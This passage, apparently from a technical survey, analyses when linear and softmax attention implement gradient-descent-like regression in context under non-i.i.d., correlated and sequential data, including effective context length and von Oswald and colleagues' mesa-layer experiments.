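Suppose the pair (2, 4) appears twice in the earlier prompt of (1, 2) and (2, 4). The average of $x\cdot y$ then rises from 5 to 6, so the step of 0.4 gives a weight of 2.4 instead of 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 7.2 instead of 6. Least squares still gives a weight of 2, because the repeated pair fits the same rule.

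With independent draws, imbalances among the sampled inputs fade as the prompt grows. Suppose each input is 1 or 2 with equal odds and the layer uses the best step size for its prompts. With 100 independent examples, the squared error is 0.36% of the labels' variance. If the 100 examples are ten independent pairs, each repeated ten times, the error is 3.5%, the same as for a prompt of ten independent examples. If a single pair is repeated throughout the prompt, the best step size drops from 0.4 to 0.29 and the error stays at 26% however long the prompt is.

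In these prompts, every task has the same input distribution, the query is a fresh draw, and the order of the pairs doesn't affect the correct answer. Only the convergence of the averages is worse. Inputs that are correlated but not identical have a milder effect, which Letey and colleagues measure by an effective context length.

Part of the loss comes from the layer, not the data. In one dimension without noise, a single pair determines the weight, so even a prompt that repeats one pair contains enough information for a perfect prediction. The layer's prediction is imperfect because it divides by the expected squared input instead of the actual squared input in the prompt. In higher dimensions, or with noisy labels, repetition also gives least squares less information.

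### Independent inputs with a varying covariance

Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the examples within each prompt are independent but their covariance differs between prompts. For each prompt, they chose a diagonal covariance matrix with random variances and drew the examples and the query independently from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance. Training still converges to a global minimum, but the model at that minimum no longer predicts well.

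When both the training prompts and the test prompt are very long, the layer multiplies the true weight of a coordinate with variance $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}.$$

For variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the two expectations are 2 and 6, so the factor is $\lambda/3$. This factor is correct only for coordinates whose variance is 3. Averaged over prompts, the prediction is one third of the correct value. The squared error is one third of the labels' variance, and adding more independent examples does not reduce it. The layer's step is this small because overshooting on high-variance coordinates adds more error than undershooting on the rest.

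The overshoot on inputs of 10 and 20 in the earlier example was the same failure. If the examples' inputs are $c$ times as large as in training, the prediction for a given query is $c^2$ times too large. Zhang and colleagues show that, in long prompts, changing the distribution of tasks does no harm, and neither does changing the query's distribution as long as the examples' inputs keep the distribution they had in training.

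When the input covariance varies between prompts, the examples are still i.i.d. given the task, if the covariance counts as part of the task. The independence in the standard theorems is also conditional on the task. One could object that the inputs are dependent when the covariance is not given, because early inputs in a prompt indicate how large its variances are and so help predict the size of later inputs. But the same conditioning applies in both settings, and the difference is that tasks no longer share one input distribution. The guarantee for a single layer therefore depends heavily on the shared covariance, which is a separate assumption from independence.

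Autoregressive sequences also lack a shared covariance, and Cole and colleagues give this as the intuitive reason for their lower bound on a single layer's error.

More layers can compensate for a varying covariance, depending on how the network was trained. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied deep linear attention with independent examples. If the covariance is the same in every prompt, one layer is enough for very long prompts and further layers bring no benefit. The resulting network is brittle, though. In one dimension, a network of $L$ layers that trained on inputs with variance $\lambda$ and then receives a long prompt with variance $\lambda'$ leaves a fraction

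$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda}\Big)^{L}$$

of the weight unlearned. If the variance has halved, each layer halves the remaining error. If it has tripled, each layer doubles the error, so a deeper network does worse.

Bordelon and colleagues then rotated the covariance at random for each prompt, which keeps the variances the same but changes their directions. No fixed matrix can undo a rotation that changes with every prompt, and training produced a multiple of the identity, which is plain gradient descent with a single step size. In this setting, depth helps even with unlimited examples. For example, if two directions have variances of 4 and 1, the best single step leaves 11% of the labels' variance unexplained. A step of size 1/4 followed by a step of size 1 leaves none unexplained, because the first step corrects the direction with variance 4 and the second corrects the other. Softmax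 models that Bordelon and colleagues trained also improved with depth.

Larger networks can also partly adapt. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. A model trained only on identity covariance worked on random covariances at the original scale, but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances improved results at larger scales, though the models still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance. Errors also rose sharply when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is position encodings that training never updated, rather than the regression procedure.

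### Labels that share more than the rule

For example, a prompt might have the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, with each label equal to twice the input plus an offset of 1, which gives the labels −3, −1, 3 and 5. The offset is constant within a prompt but varies randomly between prompts, so it acts as noise shared by all the labels. The average of $x\cdot y$ is 5, and multiplying it by the step size of 0.4 recovers the weight of 2 exactly. For a query of 3, the layer predicts 6, but the correct answer is 7.

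In this case, the inputs can be independent, their covariance can be the same for every task, and the order of the examples does not matter. The averages still converge at the usual rate, because the offset times the average input tends to zero. The prediction is wrong because the other labels carry information about the query's label beyond the weight $w$, and the sum of $y_i x_i$ discards it. Adding a constant 1 to every input vector would fix this example by making the offset part of the linear rule.

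Dependence between the examples and the query can also reduce the error. Li and colleagues modelled the retrieval of examples that resemble the query by giving each example's input a correlation of $\alpha$ with the query in every coordinate. The examples then vary more along the query's direction, which strengthens the part of the sum that matters for the query's label. For large $d$ and $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, the error is approximately what independent data would give with $\alpha^2d+1$ times as many examples. In 20 dimensions, a correlation of 0.22 has about the same effect as doubling the number of examples. With 20 examples, it reduces the error from about 50% of the labels' variance to about 33%.

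They also studied inputs that tend to point in the direction of the task vector $w$, as when a prompt about countries makes the word "France" likely and "helium" unlikely. With the same numbers, their formula gives an error of about 20%. Such inputs tend to have a positive inner product with $w$, so the query carries information about its own label. The linear attention layer benefits from this kind of dependence but doesn't exploit all of it. A predictor could use the information before it had seen any examples, whereas linear attention with an empty prompt and zero initial weights outputs zero.

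### When order matters

Li and colleagues compared linear attention with H3 to find out when weighting every example equally is a disadvantage. H3 passes the sequence through a learned filter, so it can weight examples by their position. They proved that equal weights are optimal if the examples have the same distribution and are independent given the query and the task. Under these conditions, H3 has no advantage when both models train for a single prompt length. H3 did better than linear attention when one model had to handle all lengths up to a maximum, even with independent data.

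H3 also did better when the task changed within the prompt. In that experiment, the inputs were independent standard Gaussian vectors, but the task's weight vector moved in a straight line from one random vector at the start of the prompt to another at the end. As the prompt grows, an equally weighted gradient step, which averages $y_i x_i$, tends to the midpoint of the two vectors. This leaves an error of half the labels' variance if the query follows the final vector. A gradient step with example weights that rise linearly from −2 for the first example to 4 for the last would cancel the starting vector and recover the final one exactly in the limit.

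Order can matter even if the rule stays fixed. Suppose the inputs are independent but the label noise has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, which decays geometrically with distance. The noise term in the layer's average still shrinks at the usual rate, because the inputs it multiplies are independent with mean zero. In a long prompt, the layer therefore predicts $w\cdot x_q$, and its squared error is the variance of the noise. A better predictor would add 0.9 times the last label's deviation from the rule to this prediction, which reduces the squared error by 81%. Linear attention without position information treats the last example like any other, and each example's contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

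## Correlated examples of a fixed regression task

Suppose the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed within a prompt, but each input resembles the ones before it. Li and colleagues' theorem implies that a single linear attention layer still does best by taking one preconditioned gradient step. But neighbouring examples partly repeat each other, so the step is only as accurate as it would be on a shorter prompt of independent examples, whose length Letey and colleagues calculated.

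### The effective context length

In their model of correlated inputs, $K_{ab}$ is the correlation between the inputs at positions $a$ and $b$. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the label noise is independent across examples with variance $\rho$. The inputs are scaled so that the noiseless part of a label has variance 1, which makes $\rho$ the noise-to-signal ratio.

Letey and colleagues analyse a reduced form of linear attention, which predicts

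$$\hat y_q=x_q^{\top}G\,\Big(\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Big)+(x_q\cdot g)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i^2 .$$

The first term is a preconditioned gradient step from zero weights. The second adds a fixed linear function of the query, scaled by the average squared label. This second term does not help when $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, because flipping the sign of $w$ flips the sign of the correct answer but leaves the term unchanged. The best $G$ and $g$ for a given set of training prompts have a closed form, so the analysis does not have to track training.

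The dimension $d$ and the prompt length $n$ then grow in proportion to each other, while the number of training prompts grows as $d^2$ and the number of distinct training tasks as $d$. In this limit, the error on new prompts approaches a fixed value. If the query is independent of the examples, that value is the same as for a prompt of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,n,\qquad k_2=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)}{n}=\frac1n\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}K_{ab}^2 ,$$

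independent examples with the same noise. This is the effective context length. The equivalence extends to the errors that come from limited training data, because the prompt length enters the whole formula only through the quantity $(k_2+\rho)\,d/n$.

The number $k_2$ measures redundancy. It is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, averaged over the prompt. Independent examples give $k_2=1$. The earlier prompt of ten independent pairs, each repeated ten times, has $k_2=10$, so for noiseless labels its effective length is 10. The sign of a correlation is irrelevant because the inputs $x$ and $-x$ give the same information about $w$, so the correlations are squared.

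For a prompt of 100 examples in which neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9, inputs two places apart have a correlation of 0.81, and so on. An example in the middle contributes 1 for itself, 0.81 for each neighbour and 0.66 for each input two places away, which adds up to about 9.5. Examples near the ends have fewer neighbours, and the average is 9.08. With $\rho=0.1$, the effective length is $100\times1.1/9.18$, or about 12. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

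| Correlation between neighbours | $k_2$ | Effective length of 100 examples, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 2.88 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 9.08 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 56.6 | 1.9 |

Correlation reduces the effective length less when the labels are noisier. At a correlation of 0.9, the effective length is 11 without noise and 20 when the noise is as large as the signal. Similar inputs add little information about the rule, but the noise in each label is independent, so averaging over similar examples reduces it. The error still rises with the noise.

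### The same result from the gradient step

The effective length also follows from the formula for the best preconditioner in the previous section, which contains a double sum over pairs of examples. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance in every direction, the term for examples $a$ and $b$ averages to $1+(d+1)K_{ab}^2$ times the identity matrix. With noiseless labels, an independent query and unlimited training prompts, the error of the best step as a fraction of the labels' variance is then

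$$\frac{d+1}{n/k_2+d+1}.$$

This is the expression Li and colleagues found for independent examples, with $n/k_2$ in place of $n$. It is exact for any dimension and prompt length. In 20 dimensions, the 100 correlated examples leave an error of 66%, compared with 17% for 100 independent ones.

With noise or limited training data, the formula of Letey and colleagues is asymptotic, so it is only approximate for a real prompt. The error can be small. For 20-dimensional inputs and unlimited training prompts, the effective length in the worked example is 11.94, while the formula gives 11.98.

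A single number is enough because the one-step prediction is linear in $\hat\Sigma$, the average of $x_ix_i^{\top}$ over the prompt. Its squared error therefore depends only on the first two moments of $\hat\Sigma$. Ridge regression and least squares invert a matrix built from $\hat\Sigma$, so they depend on much more of $K$. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives formulas for the error of ridge regression on the same type of correlated data, and these formulas depend on all the eigenvalues of $K$.

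In 20 dimensions without noise, a gradient step has an error of 66% on the 100 examples with neighbour correlation 0.9 and 68% on the ten pairs repeated ten times. Least squares has no error on the first prompt, because the inputs are similar but still span all 20 dimensions, and an error of 50% on the second, because ten distinct inputs leave half of the dimensions undetermined. The effective length of 12 therefore describes what a single gradient step can extract from the prompt, and a better procedure may extract more.

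Atanasov and colleagues also allow correlated label noise, which Letey and colleagues exclude. The best estimator then minimises a squared error weighted by the inverse of the noise's correlation matrix, whereas the empirical risk in the standard construction gives every example the same weight.

### Experiments with trained models

Letey and colleagues tested the formula on trained linear attention, softmax attention, and softmax attention with the feed-forward blocks of a normal transformer, although the theory covers only reduced linear attention. They used 32-dimensional inputs, 128 examples per prompt, 4,096 training prompts with 320 distinct tasks, and noise of variance 0.01. When the query was independent of the examples, the error on correlated prompts was close to the error on independent prompts of the effective length.

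Deeper transformers can resemble least squares instead. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture on noisy linear regression. In one experiment, each input was 0.4 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length, so the correlation neither made it fail nor helped it.

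Cao and colleagues conclude that transformers are much less sensitive to correlated inputs than classical estimators are. This experiment doesn't support that claim, because the two were about equally sensitive. The test was also mild, because a correlation of 0.4 gives a $k_2$ of about 1.4, which would reduce the effective number of examples by less than a third even for a single gradient step.

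### A query that resembles the examples

If the query continues the sequence, it resembles the last few examples, so their labels help predict its label. Letey and colleagues found that this resemblance reduced the error in all the models they tested. They describe the gain as "relatively modest" for linear attention and "much larger" for softmax attention.

The gain for a gradient step can be calculated in the noiseless case. Let $k_a$ be the correlation between the query and example $a$. Two further sums then matter:

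$$k_0=\sum_{a=1}^{n}k_a^2,\qquad k_1=\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}k_aK_{ab}k_b .$$

The first measures how strongly the query resembles the examples. The second also takes into account how far those examples resemble each other. With unlimited training prompts, the error of the best step as a fraction of the labels' variance is

$$1-\frac{\big(1+(d+1)k_0/n\big)^2}{1+(d+1)(k_2+2k_0)/n+(d^2+3d+4)k_1/n^2}.$$

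If the query is the next input in the sequence, $k_0$ is 4.3 and $k_1$ is 41 for the 100 examples with neighbour correlation 0.9. In 20 dimensions, the error for this query is 45%, compared with 66% for an independent query.

Multiplying the last label by 0.9 is much simpler and predicts the query's label better, with an error of 19%. It works because the query is 0.9 times the last input plus a fresh random part. This rule uses one example and does not estimate $w$. Linear attention cannot easily imitate it, because it weights each example only in proportion to that example's similarity to the query. The last example gets the largest weight on average, but dozens of less relevant ones also contribute to the sum.

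Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax attention gains more because it can put most of its weight on the most informative examples for each query. This would bring the prediction closer to the label of the most similar example. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because their theory does not cover softmax attention and they did not examine how the trained softmax models made their predictions.

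A model can have a lower error on such queries without having learned the rule better. Atanasov and colleagues show that, for ridge regression, testing on points close in time to the training data underestimates the error on later points. By the same reasoning, a transformer that does well on the next input in a sequence may do much worse on an unrelated input with the same $w$.

### When correlations span the prompt

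The theory of Letey and colleagues requires correlations that fade over a distance much shorter than the prompt. If that distance grows in proportion to the prompt, adding examples stops helping. Suppose the correlation length $\xi$, over which correlations fall by a factor of about 2.7, is always a tenth of the prompt's length. Without noise, the effective length then stays near 10.5 however many examples the prompt contains, while the theory assumes that the effective length grows in proportion to the dimension.

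Strong correlations also undermine the assumption that all long prompts have nearly the same statistics. The gradient step depends on the sum of $y_ix_i$, and the squared length of this sum must settle near its average. Letey and colleagues show that this requires

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K^4)}{\big(\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\big)^2}\to0 .$$

The ratio is $1/n$ for independent inputs and 1 if all inputs are identical. For exponentially decaying correlations, it is roughly proportional to $\xi/n$. In the worked example it is about 0.22, compared with 0.01 for 100 independent inputs. In high dimensions, the squared length therefore varies between prompts by about two thirds of its mean, compared with about a seventh for independent inputs. The effective length of 12 thus describes the average error, and the error on individual prompts can be much higher or lower. The theory does not cover the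 last row of the table, where correlations extend over the whole prompt.

The proof assumes that $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ stay bounded as the prompt grows, which is stricter than this condition. In simulations, the formula also worked when they grew, but more slowly than the prompt length. Letey and colleagues leave the theory of stronger correlations to future work.

### A bound for arbitrary dependence

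In *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios*, Shen, Wang and Xiang (2026) aim for a guarantee for softmax transformers and text prompts that doesn't assume a linear rule. They write softmax attention as one gradient step on a linear model of transformed tokens. The loss for this step is linear in the model's weights and has no minimum, unlike the squared error in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. Like the identity of Dherin and colleagues, this equivalence reveals little about what the layer learns.

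Their "weak dependence" assumption concerns attention scores. The exponential of each score must be bounded, and its expected value given the earlier tokens must on average stay above some positive constant. These conditions make the softmax denominator grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations $N$, so replacing one demonstration has an effect of order $1/N$. But they do not limit how strongly the examples depend on each other. If the tokens and the network's weights are bounded, then the scores are bounded too, and their exponentials always exceed some positive constant. Even a prompt that repeats one example therefore satisfies the assumption.

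The bound says that, with high probability, the expected loss on the query is at most the sum of four parts:

- the average expected loss on each demonstration, given the ones before it;
- terms of order $L/N+1/\sqrt N$ for a network of $L$ layers;
- a discrepancy term for the mismatch between the distributions of the demonstrations and the query;
- an error from approximating softmax with a finite number of random features.

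The stated rate of $1/\sqrt N$ applies only to the second part. The harm from dependence appears in the discrepancy, which need not shrink as the prompt grows. For example, if every demonstration is the same, a low loss on the next repetition is no evidence of a low loss on a different query.

The bound is also loose. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, the $1/\sqrt N$ term alone is 0.54 with 100 demonstrations, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 11,800 demonstrations. The analysis omits skip connections and layer normalisation, and the approximation error can grow exponentially with depth. Shen and colleagues report that experiments support the predicted scaling, but the conference paper contains no experimental results and refers readers to a longer version.

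*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of In-context Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound whose discrepancy term compares the prompt with the training data. It also finds that errors accumulate over successive predicted tokens, so the guarantee can fail for long outputs.

Neither bound measures how much information correlated examples share. Shen and colleagues count the 100 examples in the worked case as $N=100$, whereas the formula of Letey and colleagues reduces them to about 12. For a fixed linear rule, the gradient-descent account therefore still holds when inputs are correlated, but with fewer usable examples.

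## Gradient steps on sequences that supply their own labels

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues tested the gradient descent hypothesis on sequences. For each training sequence, they drew a random orthogonal matrix $W$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. They generated 50 observations, usually with ten coordinates each, from a random starting vector by the rule $x_{t+1}=Wx_t+\varepsilon_t$. The training loss was the squared error in predicting the next observation, summed over all positions. Since $W$ was new for each sequence, a network could not store it in its weights and had to estimate it from the sequence.

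### One layer, one step at every position

After $t$ observations, the sequence contains $t-1$ complete examples, because each observation is the label of the one before. A linear model with matrix $\Phi$ predicts the next observation as $\Phi x_t$, and its empirical risk, written as a sum instead of an average, is

$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\|x_{i+1}-\Phi x_i\|^2 .$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ from a starting matrix $\Phi_0$ changes the prediction to

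$$\Phi_0x_t+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}(x_{i+1}-\Phi_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_t).$$

The sum again has the form of linear attention, but each term needs two neighbouring observations, one for the score and both for the error. Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper therefore assumes tokens with three parts, $e_t=(\Phi_0x_t,\;x_t,\;x_{t-1})$, and uses the matrices

$$W_K^{\top}W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&I&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad PW_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&\eta I&-\eta\Phi_0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

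The first product makes the score between tokens $i$ and $t$ equal to $x_{i-1}\cdot x_t$. The second maps token $i$ to the scaled error $\eta(x_i-\Phi_0x_{i-1})$ and writes it into the first part of the token, where it updates the initial prediction.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the sum at position $t$ contains exactly the pairs that are complete by then. One pass through the layer therefore takes a gradient step for every position at once, each on its own risk $L_t$. Unlike the query in a regression prompt, the current token can safely attend to itself, because $(x_{t-1},x_t)$ is a real example.

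Because $L_t$ is a sum, the gradient step grows with the number of examples. For the sequence 1, 1, 1, … and a starting weight of zero, one step with step size 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5 on five pairs, the correct weight of 1 on ten, and 2 on twenty. A step size stored in the layer's weights is the same at every position, so it cannot be right for all of them.

### Why stacked layers are biased

Without a mask, stacked layers take successive gradient steps on one linear model. A causal mask gives each position its own model, fitted only to the examples up to that point. The next layer then sums the errors of these models, and the models at the start of the prompt are fitted to only one or two examples.

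Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, calculated the effect for regression prompts. As the number of masked layers grows, the weights at position $j$ approach

$$w_j=w_{j-1}+\frac{y_j-w_{j-1}\cdot x_j}{\|x_j\|^2}\,x_j .$$

This rule fits each new example exactly, even if that worsens the fit to earlier ones. In one dimension, the last example alone determines the weight. If two examples with an input of 1 have noisy labels of 2.2 and then 1.8, least squares gives a weight of 2.0, but the masked stack gives 1.8.

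The bias also appears without noise. With 40 examples in 16 dimensions, the query error of the masked stack stayed above 0.1 however many layers Ding and colleagues added, while the error of the unmasked stack kept falling. An infinitely deep masked stack needed more than 100 examples to get below 0.01. They also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same task. The error was 0.016 with the mask and 0.0025 when the examples could all attend to each other.

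If the labels contain no noise, the bias fades as the sequence grows. The rule above is the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method that solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time, and it works if the equations share a solution. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) uses a related procedure to prove that a stack of identical masked layers can predict noiseless orthogonal sequences. For linear attention, the error falls exponentially with sequence length for almost every $W$ and starting vector. The paper also shows that a softmax layer with two heads and a feed-forward network can approximate the combined tokens assumed in Proposition 1 to any desired accuracy.

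### Depth as a matrix inverse

Proposition 2 avoids the bias by using depth differently. Least squares with a small penalty on large weights predicts

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^{\top}\Big)A_t^{-1}x_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^{\top}+\frac1\lambda I,$$

where $1/\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is what a gradient step of size 1 from zero computes. If the earlier layers replace $x_t$ by $A_t^{-1}x_t$, one gradient step in the last layer therefore completes the least-squares prediction.

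The earlier layers can approximate the inverse by repeating

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,(x_t-A_tz),$$

which stops changing once $A_tz=x_t$. Multiplying $z$ by $A_t$ requires the sum of $x_i\,(x_i\cdot z)$, and this is linear attention with $x_i$ as both key and value and $z$ as the query vector. The keys and values stay the same from layer to layer, so no position depends on how far another has got, and the bias does not arise.

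For the earlier series 1, 2, 4, $A_t$ is 5 if the penalty is negligible. If $z$ starts at zero and $\alpha=0.1$, four repetitions give 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, approaching 4/5. Multiplying these by the bracket, which equals 10, gives predictions of 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8. Von Oswald and colleagues use a faster version with a momentum term and separate constants for each layer.

Apart from the penalty and a factor of $t-1$, $A_t$ is the covariance of the observations so far, so the construction computes a new preconditioner at each position of each sequence. Cole and colleagues later proved that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length is enough for noisy linear systems.

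The 2023 paper also introduced the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem outright. At each position it finds the matrix

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_{\Phi}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

and outputs $\hat\Phi_tq_t$. The layer updates the inverse matrix $R$ with each new key instead of recomputing it:

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^{\top}R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^{\top}R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I .$$

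For keys of 1 and 2 and a large $\lambda$, $R$ is about 1 after the first key and about $1/(1^2 + 2^2) = 0.2$ after the second. The effective step therefore adapts to the number and size of the inputs. The mesa-layer also served as a benchmark, because a model with one mesa-layer should predict at least as well as ordinary transformers if they approximate least squares over many layers.

### Experiments on fully observed systems

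Von Oswald and colleagues first gave linear attention models the combined tokens directly. During training, a single layer's loss converged to that of one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting matrix, and the two agreed at every position in the sequence. The trained matrices had the block pattern of Proposition 1, with faint additional structure. The match also held when they replaced the orthogonal matrices with ones whose eigenvalues lay between 0.3 and 0.9.

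Six-layer linear models were harder to interpret. Each attention head had 3,200 parameters, but 16 numbers per head were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost exactly. The resulting formula did not correspond directly to Proposition 2, although six steps of Proposition 2 with tuned constants reached nearly the same loss. The six-layer model performed almost as well as a single mesa-layer.

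Standard softmax transformers with feed-forward blocks received one observation per token, so they had to combine neighbouring observations themselves. In a seven-layer model, a linear decoder could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but recovered older observations much less well. This layer's attention weights, averaged over 2,048 sequences, fell only on the current position and the one before it. When the observations revealed only part of the state, the layer copied from further back.

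The same copying step is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds the closest earlier match to the current token and outputs what followed it. Finding one match requires sharply peaked softmax weights, whereas the least-squares account needs linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first hardly changed the loss. They also found that matching becomes less accurate as the dimension rises, even when the number of observations is kept at four per dimension, while least squares is barely affected.

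As sequences grew longer, the prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer softmax models fell in almost exactly the same way as those of three and seven steps of Proposition 2. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the constants of Proposition 2 for accuracy, not to match the transformers, so the agreement is good evidence that the transformers compute something similar. But layers and steps do not correspond one to one. The seven steps were six repetitions of the inverse calculation and one gradient step, whereas the first of the transformer's seven layers was used for copying. A two-layer model with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer had the lowest error of all.

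These results depend on using a new $W$ for each sequence. When every sequence shared one fixed $W$, a single linear attention layer did far better than a gradient step, and its weights did not show the pattern of Proposition 1. The networks learned $W$ during training, so they did not need to estimate it from each sequence.

### What the probes can and cannot show

Von Oswald and colleagues looked for the algorithm inside the networks using probes, linear decoders trained to read a quantity from a layer's output. One probe decoded the next observation $x_{t+1}$, and the other an approximation to the preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}x_t$. Both became more accurate in deeper layers and at later positions, in linear and softmax models, as Proposition 2 implies.

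The target probe is weak evidence for any particular algorithm. Training forces the last layer to output a prediction of $x_{t+1}$, so any method that improves its prediction layer by layer would produce the same trend. The second probe is more specific, because there is no obvious reason for a network to represent the preconditioned input if it never approximates the inverse. But some of this probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the network approximating the inverse. The matrix $A_t^{-1}$ is positive definite, so $A_t^{-1}x_t$ always points partly in the direction of $x_t$, which is in the token from the start. The improvement with depth therefore matters more than the accuracy. In the experiment with a fixed $W$, the probe was less accurate and barely improved with depth, which suggests that its success elsewhere was not guaranteed.

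Neither probe shows that later layers use what it decodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe can succeed by picking up a feature that merely correlates with the target. Here, researchers could test for use by changing the preconditioned input inside the network and checking whether the prediction changes as Proposition 2 requires. Replacing softmax layers with linear ones is also an intervention, but it shows only that attention in the later layers is nearly linear. Several algorithms fit that description, including the Newton iterations that Fu and colleagues found to match deep transformers on regression.

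### Regression pairs read as a sequence

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested their sequence-trained transformers, without further training, on regression prompts of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, with independent Gaussian inputs and labels $y_i=Wx_i$. The error rose briefly and then fell as the prompts grew longer, so the models did learn from the examples. But the error stayed higher than a proper regression method would achieve.

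The copying layer explains both problems. It pairs every token with the one before. This correctly joins $x_i$ to $y_i$, but it also joins $y_i$ to $x_{i+1}$, which is unrelated to it. A prompt of $n$ examples therefore yields $n$ correct pairs and $n-1$ spurious ones, and a query after the last example adds one more spurious pair. Suppose the rule is to copy the input, and the prompt is the example 1, 1 followed by the query 4. The correct pair maps 1 to 1, the spurious pair maps 1 to 4, and least squares fits a weight of 2.5. The prediction is then 10 when the answer is 4, an error of 6, while predicting zero would give an error of only 4.

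Longer prompts only partly fix this. The spurious pairs cancel out in the average product of inputs and labels but still count towards the covariance of the inputs, doubling it. Least squares on all the pairs therefore tends to $W/2$, which leaves an error of a quarter of the labels' variance. Von Oswald and colleagues ran least squares on the same mixture of pairs and got an error curve similar to the transformers', including the early rise.

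Language models show a similar early rise in error, called early ascent. The spurious pairs are one possible cause, but *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also produced it in regression and discrete-token experiments by choosing particular distributions for the training data and prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the error by inserting a trained token after each label to separate it from the next input, and a trained prefix of 20 tokens reduced the error further. Their earlier models, trained directly on alternating inputs and labels, did not have this problem because their training rewarded joining only the correct pairs.

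### Later work

The 2023 experiments showed that small transformers can learn to behave like least-squares solvers when trained on simple synthetic sequences. Theory has since confirmed this only under restrictions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to the one-step predictor if the data satisfy a certain condition, but does not generally lead to plain gradient descent. Xu and Fang extend the multi-step construction to softmax attention, but they assume every position already has a long context and do not show that training finds the required weights.

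Later work developed the mesa-layer as a component of language models. The original version processed tokens in order. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced its recursive update with an iterative solver that handles many positions in parallel, and added gates that let the layer forget old tokens. At 400 million parameters, the original trained about ten times more slowly than the new version, and its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was about 23% higher. With a billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training text, the new model matched a transformer's average perplexity, predicting better early in a text and worse later. On tests of recalling facts from the prompt, it scored 42%, ahead of the other recurrent models but behind the transformer's 52%.

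A layer built to solve least squares can be useful whether or not ordinary transformers learn to solve it, so MesaNet's performance is not evidence for the hypothesis. The gap in recall is consistent with softmax being better at picking out single items. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) also treats the mesa-layer as a design tool. A trained linear layer can be rewritten as linear attention over its training examples. The paper replaces linear attention in that formula with the mesa-layer and obtains a known second-order training method.

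## Why one gradient step mispredicts dynamic sequences

A linear attention layer can take a gradient step at every position of a sequence that supplies its own labels, but the step is often the wrong size. Suppose the sequence follows $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$ without noise. From a zero matrix, one step of size $\eta$ on the average risk predicts

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\eta\,W\hat\Sigma\,x_t,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

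The one-step prediction is correct only if $\eta\hat\Sigma x_t=x_t$. When regression prompts share an input covariance, training can find a suitable step in advance. But in a dynamic sequence, $\hat\Sigma$ depends on the starting point and the rule, which can both change from one sequence to the next.

### The best weights for noiseless sequences

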